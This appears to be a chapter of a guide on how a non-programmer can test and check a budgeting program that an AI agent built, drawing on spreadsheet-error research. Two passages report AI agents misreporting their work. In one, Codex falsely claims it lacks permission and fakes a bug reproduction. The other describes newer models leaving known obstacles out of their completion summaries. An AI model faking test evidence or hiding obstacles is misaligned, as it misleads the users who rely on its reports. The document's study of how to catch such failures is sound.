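The 91% applies to public web applications, some built for many users, not to a script on the translator's laptop. Most access-control and login faults are harmless if no stranger can reach the program, so for a one-off program, having no public web address removes more risk than any of the prompts in the table. If the translator needs the figure on their phone, the program can save it to a file that syncs there, without exposing the bank data.

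Even then, private data can leak. One user in the study published a project's code online along with a backup of its database, which included names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The translator could make a similar mistake by sending an accountant a workbook with a year of private transactions on a hidden sheet. Thorne and Collins recommend sending a PDF or another plain format instead of the workbook, so the recipient gets only what the sender can see. It is still worth opening the new file before sending it.

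### What containment cannot prevent

Suppose the translator has done all of this, so the program runs in a sandbox, reads a copy of the bank export, has no internet connection and can't change anything. In March it mistakes an agency payment for a transfer from savings. The translator trusts the resulting figure and spends €600 that should have gone on tax. No limit on the program could have prevented this, because it was the translator who spent the money.

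Much of the damage in the spreadsheet collection happened because people relied on wrong numbers. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that it had lost about $92 million because someone had entered a wrong date when calculating the index that the fund has to follow. The spreadsheet gave a wrong number to people who had no reason to doubt it, without deleting or leaking anything. A program that only gives advice can do the same every month.

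Containment also doesn't help when a program fails to do something it should. If a medication log doesn't show that a dose is due, there is no action for a preview to display or a limit to block. Backups don't help much with damage that builds up slowly, either. If the translator's program has been filing refunds under the wrong heading since January, every backup made since then contains the mistake, so restoring one in November brings back the wrong records.

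The translator can catch errors like these only by comparing the program's results with something they have better reason to trust. To do that, they first have to decide what the right results are.

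## Stating what the program should do and testing it

Every test of a program needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. An agent can easily invent inputs, so the hard part is knowing the right outputs. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. As MacIver (2018) explains, nobody can judge whether software is correct without knowing what it is supposed to do.

A reference answer is a solution to the problem for one input, obtained from a source other than the program. A company that sells tax software can pay an accountant to work out a few hundred. A lone user often has none, partly because people ask for a program when they don't want to do the calculation themselves.

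An agent needs a person's rules in writing, but the person may never have put them into words. Ko and colleagues note that end-user programmers' requirements can stay implicit and may not even be conscious.

According to DevelopSense, a website about software testing, testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, the translator may not know last month's exact income, but can tell that a figure higher than the total paid into the account is wrong.

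### Writing the requirement as examples

"Count client payments as income" sounds clear, but the agent still has to decide what a client payment looks like. The translator can leave less to chance by writing down sample transactions, with the right treatment beside each one, before the agent writes any code:

- €1,800 in from a translation agency: income
- €2,000 in from the translator's own savings account: ignore
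- €60 in from a software company, for a cancelled subscription: subtract from expenses
- €40 out for a train ticket to a client's office: expense
- €40 out for a train ticket to a wedding: ignore

The last two examples expose a problem before it does any harm. Both tickets look the same in the export, so no program can distinguish them using only the bank data. The translator has to supply more information, such as a list of the dates they visited clients, or have the program ask about every train ticket. If the request had only mentioned "business travel", the agent would have had to guess.

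Examples also help people who are learning to program. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2022) say in *Making Hay from Wheats* that novices often start coding with a poor understanding of the task and end up solving the wrong problem. They see promise in having students write examples first and giving them feedback by running those examples against flawed versions of the program. The translator can do something similar by asking the agent for a copy of the program with one rule deliberately wrong. If every example still gives the right answer, the examples are too easy to catch the mistake. Students write the code themselves, though, so it is an inference that the method works as well with agents.

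The translator should withhold some examples from the agent. If the agent has seen them all, it may write a rule that recognises only the exact description in the sample transfer and misses the next transfer because its description is different. Testing the program on a few unseen examples with other names, dates and amounts would reveal this.

### Rules that nobody stated

The hardest faults to test for are missing requirements. If the translator forgets to tell the agent about clients who pay in dollars, they will probably forget to test a dollar payment too. Checking that the tests have run every line of the program does not help, because the program contains no lines for the missing rule.

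Old bank exports are a better guide than memory to the cases the program must handle. The translator can have the agent list everyone they paid or were paid by in the last two years, with one sample transaction for each, and then write down how the program should treat each name. With 80 names, this might take an hour. The list would turn up the savings account, the software refund and the client who once paid two invoices together.

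Two years of exports will still miss some events. An event that happens once every two years on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in them. To find such events, the translator can ask the agent which common freelance situations the list leaves out, then pick the ones that could apply to their own work.

### Where reference answers come from

The strongest reference answers are past cases that the translator worked out by hand before the program existed. Suppose they did last year's accounts in a notebook. If the program gives the same income and expenses for all twelve months, it either applied every rule that mattered last year correctly or made only mistakes that didn't affect the totals. But these answers cover only what happened that year, and the notebook may contain errors. DevelopSense stresses that every reference is fallible, so when the program and the notebook disagree,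 the translator should find the transaction responsible before deciding which one to correct.

Some differences from the reference don't matter, such as one in the tenth decimal place when the user needs only two or three, an example DevelopSense gives. The translator might require income to match to the cent, since it is simple addition, and the set-aside amount to match to the nearest euro. These tolerances, like the list of checks, are best decided before running the program.

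An outside total is the next best source. The bank reports the balance at the start and end of each month, and the difference must equal the money that came in minus the money that went out. If the program puts each transaction under exactly one heading, including headings for private spending and transfers, the totals for the headings must add up to the same difference. This check catches a row that the program skipped, a row it counted twice, and an amount of "1.250,00" that it read as 1.25. It does not catch a row under the wrong heading. When the translator moves €2,000 out of savings, the balance rises by €2,000 whether the program calls the money a transfer or income.

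Checking relations between runs is a weaker test still, but it doesn't require the translator to know the right answer. The translator runs the program on two related inputs and checks that the results are related as they should be. For example, shuffling the rows of an export should not change the results. If it does, the program depends on row order, perhaps because it matches each refund with the purchase on the line above. If the file is split in two, the income totals for the halves should add up to the total for the whole file. A program that always skips the last row would usually fail this check, because it would skip one row in the whole file but two across the halves.

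Choosing a relation takes some thought, because it has to hold for a correct program. The income totals for the two halves of the file add up to the total for the whole file, but the set-aside amounts would not if the program deducted a tax-free allowance, because it would deduct the allowance once for each half. Checking relations is also a poor way to catch misunderstandings. A program that counts savings transfers as income will do so whatever the order of the entries and whichever half of the file they are in, so it passes both tests.

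Some software looks for inconsistencies within a single file. Ko and colleagues describe UCheck, a spreadsheet tool that uses row and column labels as a guide. If a formula in the "Oranges" column adds two numbers from the "Apples" column, UCheck reports a likely mistake. Other tools flag values that don't fit the pattern of the rest. The translator could ask for a list of the transactions that least resemble any earlier ones, since an unstated rule is most likely to matter there. A separately built second program can also supply answers to compare against, although both programs may make the same mistake.

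### Eight tests for the translator's program

For a first set of tests, the translator can make up a small December export and work out the answers by hand. It has four transactions: payments of €1,800 and €1,200 from two agencies, a €60 software subscription and a €40 train ticket to a client's office. Income is €3,000, expenses are €100, and 30% of the difference is €870. Each of the other tests changes one thing in this export, so a wrong result points to the rule responsible.

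| Test | Change to the export | Correct income | Correct expenses | Correct set-aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary month | None | €3,000 | €100 | €870 |
| 2. Savings transfer | €2,000 arrives from the translator's savings | €3,000 | €100 | €870 |
| 3. Refund | The software company refunds the €60 | €3,000 | €40 | €888 |
| 4. Duplicate row | The €1,200 payment appears twice with the same bank reference | €3,000 | €100 | €870 |
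| 5. Two equal payments | An agency pays two €400 invoices on the same day, with different references | €3,800 | €100 | €1,110 |
| 6. Foreign currency | A client pays $500, and the bank credits €460 | €3,460 | €100 | €1,008 |
| 7. Year boundary | A client pays €900 on 3 January for a December invoice | €3,000 for the old year | €100 | €870 for the old year |
| 8. Missing column | The column showing the other party's account is gone | None | None | An error message |

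Two of these answers depend on tax rules. Test 6 assumes that the translator may use the bank's euro amount, and test 7 assumes that the translator owes tax when clients pay rather than when the invoice is sent. A translator who isn't sure about either rule has found a gap in the requirement and should settle it before asking the agent to program anything.

The refund test shows why checking the final figure isn't enough. A program that wrongly counts the refund as income would report income of €3,060 and expenses of €100. The difference is still €2,960, so the set-aside amount is still €888. The mistake appears only in the two totals, and it would matter if the translator copied them into a tax return.

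Test 8 leaves out the column that the program needs to identify the translator's savings account. The program should stop and explain why, without giving a figure. If it carried on, it would produce a normal-looking figure based on a guess.

Test 5 catches a fault that a casual trial would miss. Suppose the translator loaded two exports that overlapped by a few days, saw some payments counted twice and asked the agent to remove duplicates. The agent added a rule that drops any row with the same date, payer and amount as an earlier one. The translator tries the new version on last month's export, and the total looks right. The new version also passes test 4. In test 5, however, it reports income of €3,400 instead of €3,800 because it dropped a real payment. The set-aside amount is €120 too low, and nothing on the screen looks odd. Whenever a test checks that the program leaves something out,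 a second test should check that it keeps something similar.

Eight tests can't cover all 40 rules, so the translator should add tests for other situations in their exports. Even if the program passes all eight, the translator can't use the 3/*n* rule to estimate its failure rate, because they chose these cases for being awkward, not at random from ordinary months.

### What You See Is What You Test

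Researchers at Oregon State University spent years trying to make testing easier for people who build spreadsheets but have never learned to test them. Their main method, "What You See Is What You Test", has users mark values as right while they work, and colours the spreadsheet to show how much of it they have tested. *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids* (Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues, 2002) describes how the method works in Forms/3, a research spreadsheet.

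In Forms/3, every cell with a formula starts with a red border, meaning untested. When the user sees that a cell's value is right, they tick a box in its corner. Forms/3 counts the tick as a test of that cell and of the cells that contributed to its value, and their borders turn purple and eventually blue. If the user changes an input, the ticks on the affected cells become question marks. If they edit a formula, the borders of the cells that depend on it turn back towards red.

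A cell's border turns fully blue when the user's ticks have covered every link between that cell and the cells it uses. For example, a formula in a spreadsheet of student marks might calculate the course grade one way if the final exam mark is higher than another mark, and a different way if it isn't. One tick covers only one case, so the border stays purple until the user has approved a result for the other.

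The translator's rule for removing duplicates also has two cases, keeping a row and dropping it. A trial on last month's export may test only the first. In Forms/3, a purple border would show this. For an agent-built program, the translator can instead ask the agent to use a coverage tool, which reports the parts of a program that no test has run. As with the borders, full coverage does not mean that the program has all the rules it needs.

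Users sometimes can't think of an input that would turn a border blue, so Forms/3 has a "Help Me Test" button that searches for one. The user still has to judge the result.

*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) summarises two controlled experiments that compared people who had the coloured borders with people who did not. Those with the borders tested more of the spreadsheet, with less repetition, and made more correct changes when they had to modify one. Most participants in the group's studies were second- and third-year business students. In a smaller trial of "Help Me Test", 12 people had to modify a spreadsheet, and the six who had the button did much better, according to Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of the group's studies. Those six tried their own values first and used the button when they got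 stuck.

The people who invented these tools also ran the experiments, on small problems in a research spreadsheet. The results are good evidence that people with no training test better when they can see what they have not yet tested, but they do not show how much better a translator with an agent and a coverage report would do.

### Limits that users write themselves

An assertion is a statement about a program that should always be true. In Forms/3, it is usually a range of allowed values, such as 0 to 8 for the hours someone worked on Monday. Forms/3 also uses these ranges to calculate the range of values each formula can produce. If the user allows 0 to 8 hours for each of five days and 0 to 40 for the week, but the weekly formula counts Tuesday twice, Forms/3 calculates a range of 0 to 48 and circles the conflict in red. It can detect the fault even when the week's total looks normal.

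Burnett, Cook and Pendse ran a controlled experiment with 59 end users and found that those given assertions corrected spreadsheets more accurately and efficiently than those without them. The researchers had written the assertions themselves, so the experiment measured the value of having good assertions but did not test whether ordinary users would write any.

In *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming* (2003), Wilson, Burnett and colleagues gave 16 business students two faulty spreadsheets to test and correct. A "Help Me Test" feature suggested deliberately poor assertions (ranges of allowed values), such as −1 to 0 hours for Monday, in the hope that students would be curious enough to fix them. The researchers never mentioned assertions, yet 15 of the 16 students wrote them. Edited suggestions made up 74% of the assertions in the first task but only 33% in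 the second, so the students had learned to write their own.

The students wrote 279 assertions, and 95% were identical to the ones the researchers had prepared for the earlier experiment. Red circles appeared 93 times, and in 48 of those cases the student then corrected a faulty formula. This study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these faults the students would have found anyway.

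Panko's work on confidence left open whether the more confident students did better than the others. In this study they did. The students' ratings of their own spreadsheets correlated at 0.66 and 0.52 with how correct the two spreadsheets were. These figures are rough because there were only 16 students, but confidence seems to be more informative when people have had warnings to respond to.

The translator can ask the agent to build in a few limits of this kind and to stop the program when a result breaks one. For example, monthly income might have to be between €0 and €10,000, and the total number of transactions under all the headings might have to equal the number of rows in the file. These limits can reveal errors that could otherwise go unnoticed, and unlike a test, they check every month's results. But no reasonable income range would catch the savings fault in a month when the translator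 earned €3,000 and moved €2,000, because €5,000 is a normal income.

### When people approve wrong answers

Ticking values only helps if the person judges them correctly. Ko and colleagues report studies in which between 5% and 23% of end-user programmers' judgements about spreadsheet values were wrong. People were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. At those rates, someone who judged 40 values would make between two and nine mistakes. In Forms/3, each wrong value they accepted would turn a border bluer, making the spreadsheet look better tested than it was.

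One response is to trust rejections more than approvals. Users of Forms/3 can also mark a value as wrong, and the software then shades the formulas most likely to be at fault. Researchers found that this shading became more accurate when they kept many approvals from outweighing a few rejections. Likewise, if a figure looked wrong to the translator on Monday and fine on Tuesday, they should still look up the transactions behind it.

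Professional developers also struggle to judge proposed checks. Some tools watch a program run and suggest general statements that seem to be true of it, and a developer decides which to keep. *OASIs*, a paper about a tool for improving such checks, cites research in which developers accepted between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect statements and rejected between 9.1% and 31.7% of the correct ones. *Oracle Improvement* (2019) describes two studies with 68 participants in total. When developers had to say whether a written check raised false alarms, missed faults or did neither, they were right 29% of the time, while random guessing would have been right about a third of the time. A statement about the inside of a program is harder to judge than a single bank transaction, so the translator should do better than this.

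These results matter if the agent proposes answers for the user to approve. Before the translator accepts the program, the agent could show how it treated 20 transactions from a real export, and the translator could confirm or reject each one. This takes a few minutes and is a good way to find unstated rules, because a savings transfer labelled "income" is much easier to notice than a total that is €2,000 too high. But someone who has confirmed 15 sensible answers may well confirm the sixteenth without reading it.

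Showing the translator the transactions without the agent's answers is probably safer. The translator writes down the right treatment for each, and the agent then lists where its own answers differ. This takes longer, but the translator no longer has to notice a mistake in an answer that already looks finished.

The order of the list can help too. *TerzoN* (Davis, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing tool for programmers that generates a first set of tests with one click, lets the user refine them and displays the likely bugs most prominently. The translator could ask the agent to list the transactions it was least sure about first, so that they check those while their attention is fresh.

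### Tests that the agent writes

An agent can write its own tests, run them and report within minutes that all 30 have passed. The value of that result depends on where the expected answers came from. If the agent believes that every incoming payment is income, it will set €5,000 as the expected answer in its test for a month with a savings transfer, and the faulty program will pass. Davis and colleagues identify the same problem in tools that generate tests from existing code. These tools take the expected answers from the program itself, so their tests can't show whether it is correct, although they can still show that a later change has altered a result.

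The translator should therefore supply the answers and leave the rest to the agent. The agent can turn the table of eight tests into files, run the program on each one and list any results that differ from the translator's answers, which saves the translator most of the tedious work.

Agents also tend to write undemanding tests. Luu reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026) that everyone Luu had spoken to who cares about testing thought the tests AI models write by default were poor. The compiler engineer Em Chu describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". The people who praised the tests had previously done almost no testing. Many people who make one-off programs are in the same position, so an agent's tests may well be an improvement for them, though a smaller one than a long list of passed tests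 suggests.

A test report can also be false. In mid-2025, Luu asked OpenAI's agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug into a program. After several answers that could not be right, Codex named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered a video made another way. That video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Luu got a different result when trying both versions by hand. Codex had built an artificial environment that produced a fake version of the bug, and had never reproduced the bug in the real program.

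This is one person's experience with an old model, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this. But Luu found the problem by using the real program, and the translator can do the same without reading any code. They can open the program, load two or three of the test files and compare the screen with the table. They can then raise one agency payment by €100 and run the program again. Income should rise by €100 and the set-aside amount by €30. If the agent's tests still pass with the old expected answers, they are not testing this program with this file.

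Luu thinks people should rely much less on handwritten tests. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a processor design company where about a thousand computers generated and ran tests around the clock. The company wrote almost no tests by hand, and customers encountered fewer than one significant bug a year. Luu has since used randomly generated tests on many kinds of software, and generally found more bugs this way, with fewer false alarms, than by asking an AI model to look for them. This is an experienced engineer's account rather than a controlled comparison, but other people who tried the method told Luu they found bugs immediately.

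Random tests need an automatic way to recognise a wrong result, since nobody will work out the answers to a thousand invented exports. Relations and outside totals can provide one. The agent can generate the exports, shuffle and split each one, and check that the income totals agree and the headings add up to the change in the balance. This could reveal a fault that appears only when a refund falls on the last row of a file, which the translator would be unlikely to think of. It would not reveal that the program wrongly counts savings transfers as income, so the translator's hand-worked tests are still necessary.

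Luu found that AI models were also bad at deciding how to vary the inputs. The random tests the models set up found real bugs within minutes in most projects, but missed basic cases that even a hasty human tester would have covered. Clear directions from the user improved the tests a lot. The translator should tell the agent what to vary and combine, including cases such as refunds that arrive months after the purchase, duplicate rows in foreign currencies, and exports with no income.

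## Reading the program or the agent's explanation of it

A test shows only what a program does with the inputs somebody chose. Reading the program, which software engineers call inspection, can reveal a wrong rule that no test has triggered. If the translator has never had a client who pays in dollars, a rule that adds dollars to euros will pass every test on old bank exports, but an attentive reader could spot it. The translator can't read code, so they would have to inspect the agent's explanation instead.

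### How much careful readers find

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, reused 44 slow-cooker forecasts that students had built for Panko's earlier research. The forecasts contained 97 errors in total. They gave each forecast to a different student, who had no auditing software and didn't know whether it contained any errors. These students found 54 of the errors, or 56%.

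In most inspection experiments, the researchers plant the errors themselves, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to define. The forecasts contained only mistakes that their builders had made, but the result was similar. Panko gives an average detection rate of 60% for nine spreadsheet inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Proofreaders catch about 81% of simple spelling mistakes and 66% of more complex ones.

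Aurigemma and Panko separated execution errors, which are slips, from planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong formula or number in mind. Readers found 69% of the execution errors but only 48% of the planning errors, which made up 81 of the 97 errors. Most of the faults expected in the translator's program are misunderstandings, which count as planning errors, so 56% may be too high.

Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing the software. Powell and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Galletta and others with six simple spreadsheets. People with accounting expertise found more errors, and people with spreadsheet expertise found errors faster. In a second experiment, published in 1997, people who could see the formulas did no better than people who saw only the resulting numbers. That is mildly encouraging for the translator, who knows their clients but can't read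 Python, though it may only mean that the people who could see the formulas made little use of them.

In *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), Bishop and McDaid recorded where 47 people looked while correcting a small spreadsheet of payroll and office costs that contained 42 planted errors. Thirteen were industry professionals and 34 were accounting and finance students, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008). The professionals corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, and the students 58% in 36 minutes. In a row or column of similar formulas, both groups tended to check the first few and skip many of the rest.

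People who looked at more spreadsheet cells corrected more errors, so Bishop and McDaid built a tool that highlighted every cell the user had not yet looked at. They tested 16 software students, half of whom had the tool. Students with the tool looked at 90% of the cells and corrected 62% of the errors, while the others looked at 64% and corrected 59%. With so few students, the three-point difference in errors corrected could easily be luck. The tool counted a cell as inspected once the user had selected it for more than 0.3 seconds, which is hardly long enough to check a formula. Scrolling through everything an agent has written is probably just as weak a check.

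### What a second reading adds

If a reader finds a share *d* of the errors, then *N* errors leave *N*(1 − *d*) behind. After *k* independent readings, the number left is

*N*(1 − *d*)^*k*

If each reading finds 56% of the remaining errors, a program with five errors would have 2.2 left on average after one reading and about one left after two.

This assumes that a reader is no more likely to miss an error that someone else has already missed. In practice, some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose any reader has a 90% chance of finding each of three easy errors, but only a 5% chance of finding each of the other two. The average is still 56%, but further readings reveal far fewer of the missed errors.

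| Readings | Errors left if all five are equally easy to find | Errors left if three are easy and two are hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| One | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Two | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Three | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Experience with professional code suggests that the true figures lie between those in the two columns. Many companies use a method that Michael Fagan published in 1976, in which a team studies the code and its purpose beforehand, then inspects about 100 statements in a session of no more than two hours. Aurigemma and Panko report that one round of team inspection usually finds 60% to 80% of the errors, and that individual software engineers find 40% to 60% on average. Three independent readers who each found half of the errors would find 88% between them, so team members probably miss many of the same ones. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

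Panko also compared how well individuals and groups find errors in spreadsheets. Teams of three did about as well as the individual results would predict, and Powell and colleagues explain that the groups mostly pooled errors their members had already found. Two people checking the translator's rules should therefore read them separately before comparing notes.

Professional inspection is far too expensive for most one-off programs. In Panko's experience, a commercial spreadsheet inspection takes three to five people an average of about 50 hours each. But the translator's 40 rules, written in plain words, would fit into one of Fagan's sessions. If the translator could find 56% of the wrong rules, the chance that the program still contained a fault would fall from 56% to about 30%.

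### Where auditing software helps

Auditing software can search a spreadsheet for suspicious patterns without any information about what the spreadsheet is for. Aurigemma and Panko compare it to a spell checker, which will catch "then" mistyped as "theb" but not as "them".

They tested two such programs, Excel's built-in error check and Spreadsheet Professional, on the 97 errors in the slow-cooker forecasts. Five students who already knew where the errors were ran both programs and judged whether either had usefully flagged each one. They were told to count a flag as useful if it was even slightly likely to help, but they recorded only five useful flags, all from the same student. The paper reports a success rate of 0.52%, which is five flags out of 970 chances (97 errors, five students and two programs). A fairer figure to compare with the 56% for human readers is five out of 97 errors,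 or about 5%.

Software does much better on errors that leave a visible pattern. In a 2004 study by Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people found an average of 37% of 15 planted errors, and 11 auditing tools found 27%. Both rates varied widely by type of error.

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by tools |
|---|---|---|
| A number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A formula that adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
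| A typing mistake in the data | 32% | 0% |
| A formula that leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |

A number stored as text looks normal on screen but may be left out of a total, so software is well suited to finding it. Recognising that a formula is missing a variable usually requires knowing what the formula is for.

Powell and colleagues combined software and human review in an eleven-step auditing procedure. The auditor first runs two auditing programs, then studies a map of each sheet that marks every cell as a label, a number or a formula and shows which formulas are copies. The auditor next reviews the cells that the software flagged, then every formula not yet reviewed, and finally tries a few different inputs. The auditors were students or recent graduates with about ten hours of training, and they averaged 3.25 hours per spreadsheet.

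Powell and colleagues found 483 errors in 50 spreadsheets. They found 44% of them with maps of the spreadsheets, 37% with automated tests, and 18% by reading the remaining formulas. They concluded that using auditing software is far more effective than reading without it. But reading came last, so it could find only the errors that the other steps had missed, and they acknowledge that it would have found more if it had come first. The automated tests, run in Spreadsheet Professional, produced 62,719 flags. About 90% of these pointed to cells that the auditors considered correct, and the tests missed 64% of the wrong cells.

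Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the procedure missed many errors, especially errors of reasoning. One objection is that 3.25 hours is too little, since people who inspect more than 100 to 200 lines of code an hour find a much smaller share of the errors. This objection applies mainly to the larger spreadsheets. The median spreadsheet had fewer than 200 distinct formulas, which would take an hour or two at that speed. The largest had more than 4,000, which would take at least 20 hours, but no audit lasted longer than 15.3 hours.

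Their other, stronger objection is that the auditors never spoke to the people who had built these spreadsheets, so they often had no way to know what a formula was supposed to do. Only 13 of the 483 errors the auditors found, or less than 3%, were omissions, compared with 31% and 53% in two of Panko's experiments. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because 182 of the 483 were numbers typed into formulas, which is often a risky practice rather than a wrong result. Without those, omissions are still only about 4% of the errors. The auditors probably missed omissions because nothing in the spreadsheets pointed to them.

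Auditors seem to value diagrams of a spreadsheet's structure more than warnings about its risks. In *Auditing spreadsheets*, Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016) showed eight auditors from a large accounting firm a presentation of PerfectXL, a tool still in development. Five liked its diagrams, but only three were positive about its risk warnings. The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure how many errors anyone found, and Hermans had founded the company that made the tool. One auditor said that if the tool coloured a sheet green, "then it will be correct". Relying on the colour in this way is dangerous because such software can miss most of the errors.

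Similar programs exist for code, and an agent can run one in seconds. Such a check is worth asking for because it may find a variable that the program never uses or a calculation that mixes text with numbers. It will not find the savings fault, because a line that adds every incoming payment to income is valid code. For the translator, a table that sets the program's rules side by side is a better equivalent of the map, because an odd rule stands out.

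### When the reader sees only an explanation

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people in much the same position as the translator. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and regularly used marketing data, but none had professional experience of programming or data science. Each reviewed eight AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company, and saw a plain-language account of the method and results but no code.

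Virk and Liu warned participants in a highlighted note with each task that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its flaws, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

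Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. Nearly three-quarters of the flaws that participants reported involved technical content, but they often missed flaws that took no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the AI had to explain sudden peaks in sales and ignored holidays. Most participants failed to notice, although seasonal sales are basic knowledge in marketing. In another, the AI looked for the best level of advertising but never considered spending more than the company had spent before, and all ten participants missed this.

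A second survey, with 18 new participants, tested two ways of making the explanations easier to judge. One split the text into separate steps. The other did the same and added two alternatives to each choice the AI had made. The clearest improvement came in a task that asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, where the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey had noticed this. In the second, eight of the nine people who saw only the separate steps noticed it, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

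With groups this small, a gap as wide as five out of ten against eight out of nine would arise by chance about one time in seven. That flaw was also the only one for which separate steps made a large difference. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may have prompted people to think harder, while technical ones distracted them from simple mistakes. The translator should still ask for separate steps, because they are easy to ask for and unlikely to do harm.

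These surveys used Llama 3.1, which is old by the standards of late 2026, and a current agent would probably make fewer of the same mistakes. But the study's main finding is about the readers, and there is no obvious reason why people would have become better at spotting a flaw in a confident explanation. The translator has one advantage over the marketers, because deciding whether a payment came from a client is much easier than judging a statistical method. Still, the missed holidays show that people don't always use what they know.

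### How a true explanation can hide a wrong rule

Virk and Liu made sure the explanations in their surveys were accurate by comparing each one with the code and correcting it where necessary. Readers still missed wrong choices, because an accurate account of what a program does leaves them to work out whether it should do that.

Suppose the agent tells the translator, "The program adds up incoming payments, subtracts business expenses and sets aside 30% of the difference." This accurately describes the program with the savings fault. But the translator takes "incoming payments" to mean money from clients, while the program also counts the €2,000 from savings. The translator can therefore agree with the explanation without agreeing with the rule the program follows.

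Short explanations make mistakes easier to miss. One sentence about "business expenses" may cover ten rules, including one that counts every train ticket as a business trip. A longer explanation would state each rule separately, but readers may not have the patience for it. Several of Virk and Liu's participants discussed the AI's methods only in general terms, and some wanted charts or figures instead of descriptions of the methods. One participant, a chief marketing officer, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

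Missing rules are even harder to notice, because an explanation describes what is in the program. If the agent never considered dollar payments, the explanation is unlikely to mention them. Virk and Liu found that participants were better at criticising what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. When the AI had to add new variables that might help predict sales, no participant named a variable it should have added.

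People can spot an omission when they see the missing item. In Anderson's study, 58% noticed a formula that left out a variable, one of the errors people found most often. This may be because the variable's name and value were elsewhere on the spreadsheet. The translator can similarly read the agent's rules beside the list of names from old bank exports and look for names that no rule seems to cover.

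Not counting omissions can also make spreadsheets look better than they are. Panko reports that the 44% figure for Brown and Gould's IBM experiment excludes omissions and the 63% figure includes them.

Virk and Liu's participants also had explanations that had been checked against the code, which a real user won't have. The agent may describe the rule it meant to write instead of the one it wrote. The explanation would then look right because it describes the correct rule, and only a test could reveal that the program does something else.

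### What agents leave out of their reports

When an agent finishes a job, it usually summarises what it did, and the user may read only that summary. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the company's newest models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's overview of its safety tests, in which the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but were more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports.

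For the translator, the obstacle might be a March bank export in a different format, which the agent couldn't open. Suppose the agent builds and tests the program using only the January and February files, then reports that the program handles the bank's exports and that all tests passed. Both statements are true of the files it used. The translator has no reason to suspect a problem until they load the March file, and may not notice one even then if the program misreads the file without crashing.

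The two tests show that a summary mentioning no problems is weak evidence that there were none, but they do not measure how often agents omit problems in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Asking the agent directly what went wrong therefore seems worthwhile, though an answer of "nothing" still needs checking.

### What to ask the agent for

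"Is the program correct?" is a poor question, because the translator has no way to check a yes. A useful request produces something they can compare with what they already know. Three requests cover most of the problems above:

- List every rule in plain words, one per line. Mark each one as something I told you, a general tax rule or your own assumption.
- Run the program on last year's bank exports. List every row that it skipped or couldn't read, and give the reason.
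- List every file you couldn't open, every test you didn't run and anything else that you left unfinished.

The translator should first read the rules marked as assumptions. In the earlier estimate, 94% of expected faults were in rules the translator had never mentioned. The labels are easy to check because the translator knows what they asked for. If the agent attributes a rule to the translator and the translator doesn't remember saying it, that rule needs a closer look.

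Rules are easier to judge beside the transactions they affect. The translator can ask for a table showing how many rows each rule applied to last year and the names involved. In an invented example, it might look like this:

| Rule | Source | Rows last year | Names involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money coming in counts as income | Assumption | 27 | Six translation agencies, own savings account |
| A refund from a supplier reduces expenses | Translator | 2 | Software company, office shop |
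| Train tickets are business expenses | Assumption | 14 | Rail company |
| Other purchases from listed suppliers are business expenses | Translator | 31 | Nine suppliers |
| Payments in other currencies are skipped | Assumption | 3 | One client in the United States |
| Everything else is private | Assumption | 137 | 48 shops and people |

The first rule sounds reasonable until the translator sees the savings account next to it. The third rule counted 14 tickets as business trips, but the translator remembers that two were for a wedding. The fifth left three client payments out of the translator's income. The translator can spot all three problems without knowing any code, but might have missed them in a paragraph describing the method.

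The program itself should produce the row counts and names when it runs. If the agent writes the table from memory, the table may describe the intended program rather than the actual one. The translator can check the counts by adding them up and comparing the total with the number of transactions in the export files. Here the counts add up to 214. If the files contain 220 transactions, no rule accounts for the six missing rows.

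The last row of the table, the rule for "everything else", will probably get less attention than it should. It catches anything the agent wrote no specific rule for, such as a payment to a new supplier or an unusual bank charge. The translator should look through all 48 names, even though most will be supermarkets and friends. A colleague who also freelances could read the same table separately, with the private names removed, and might notice a missing rule that they recognise from their own tax return.

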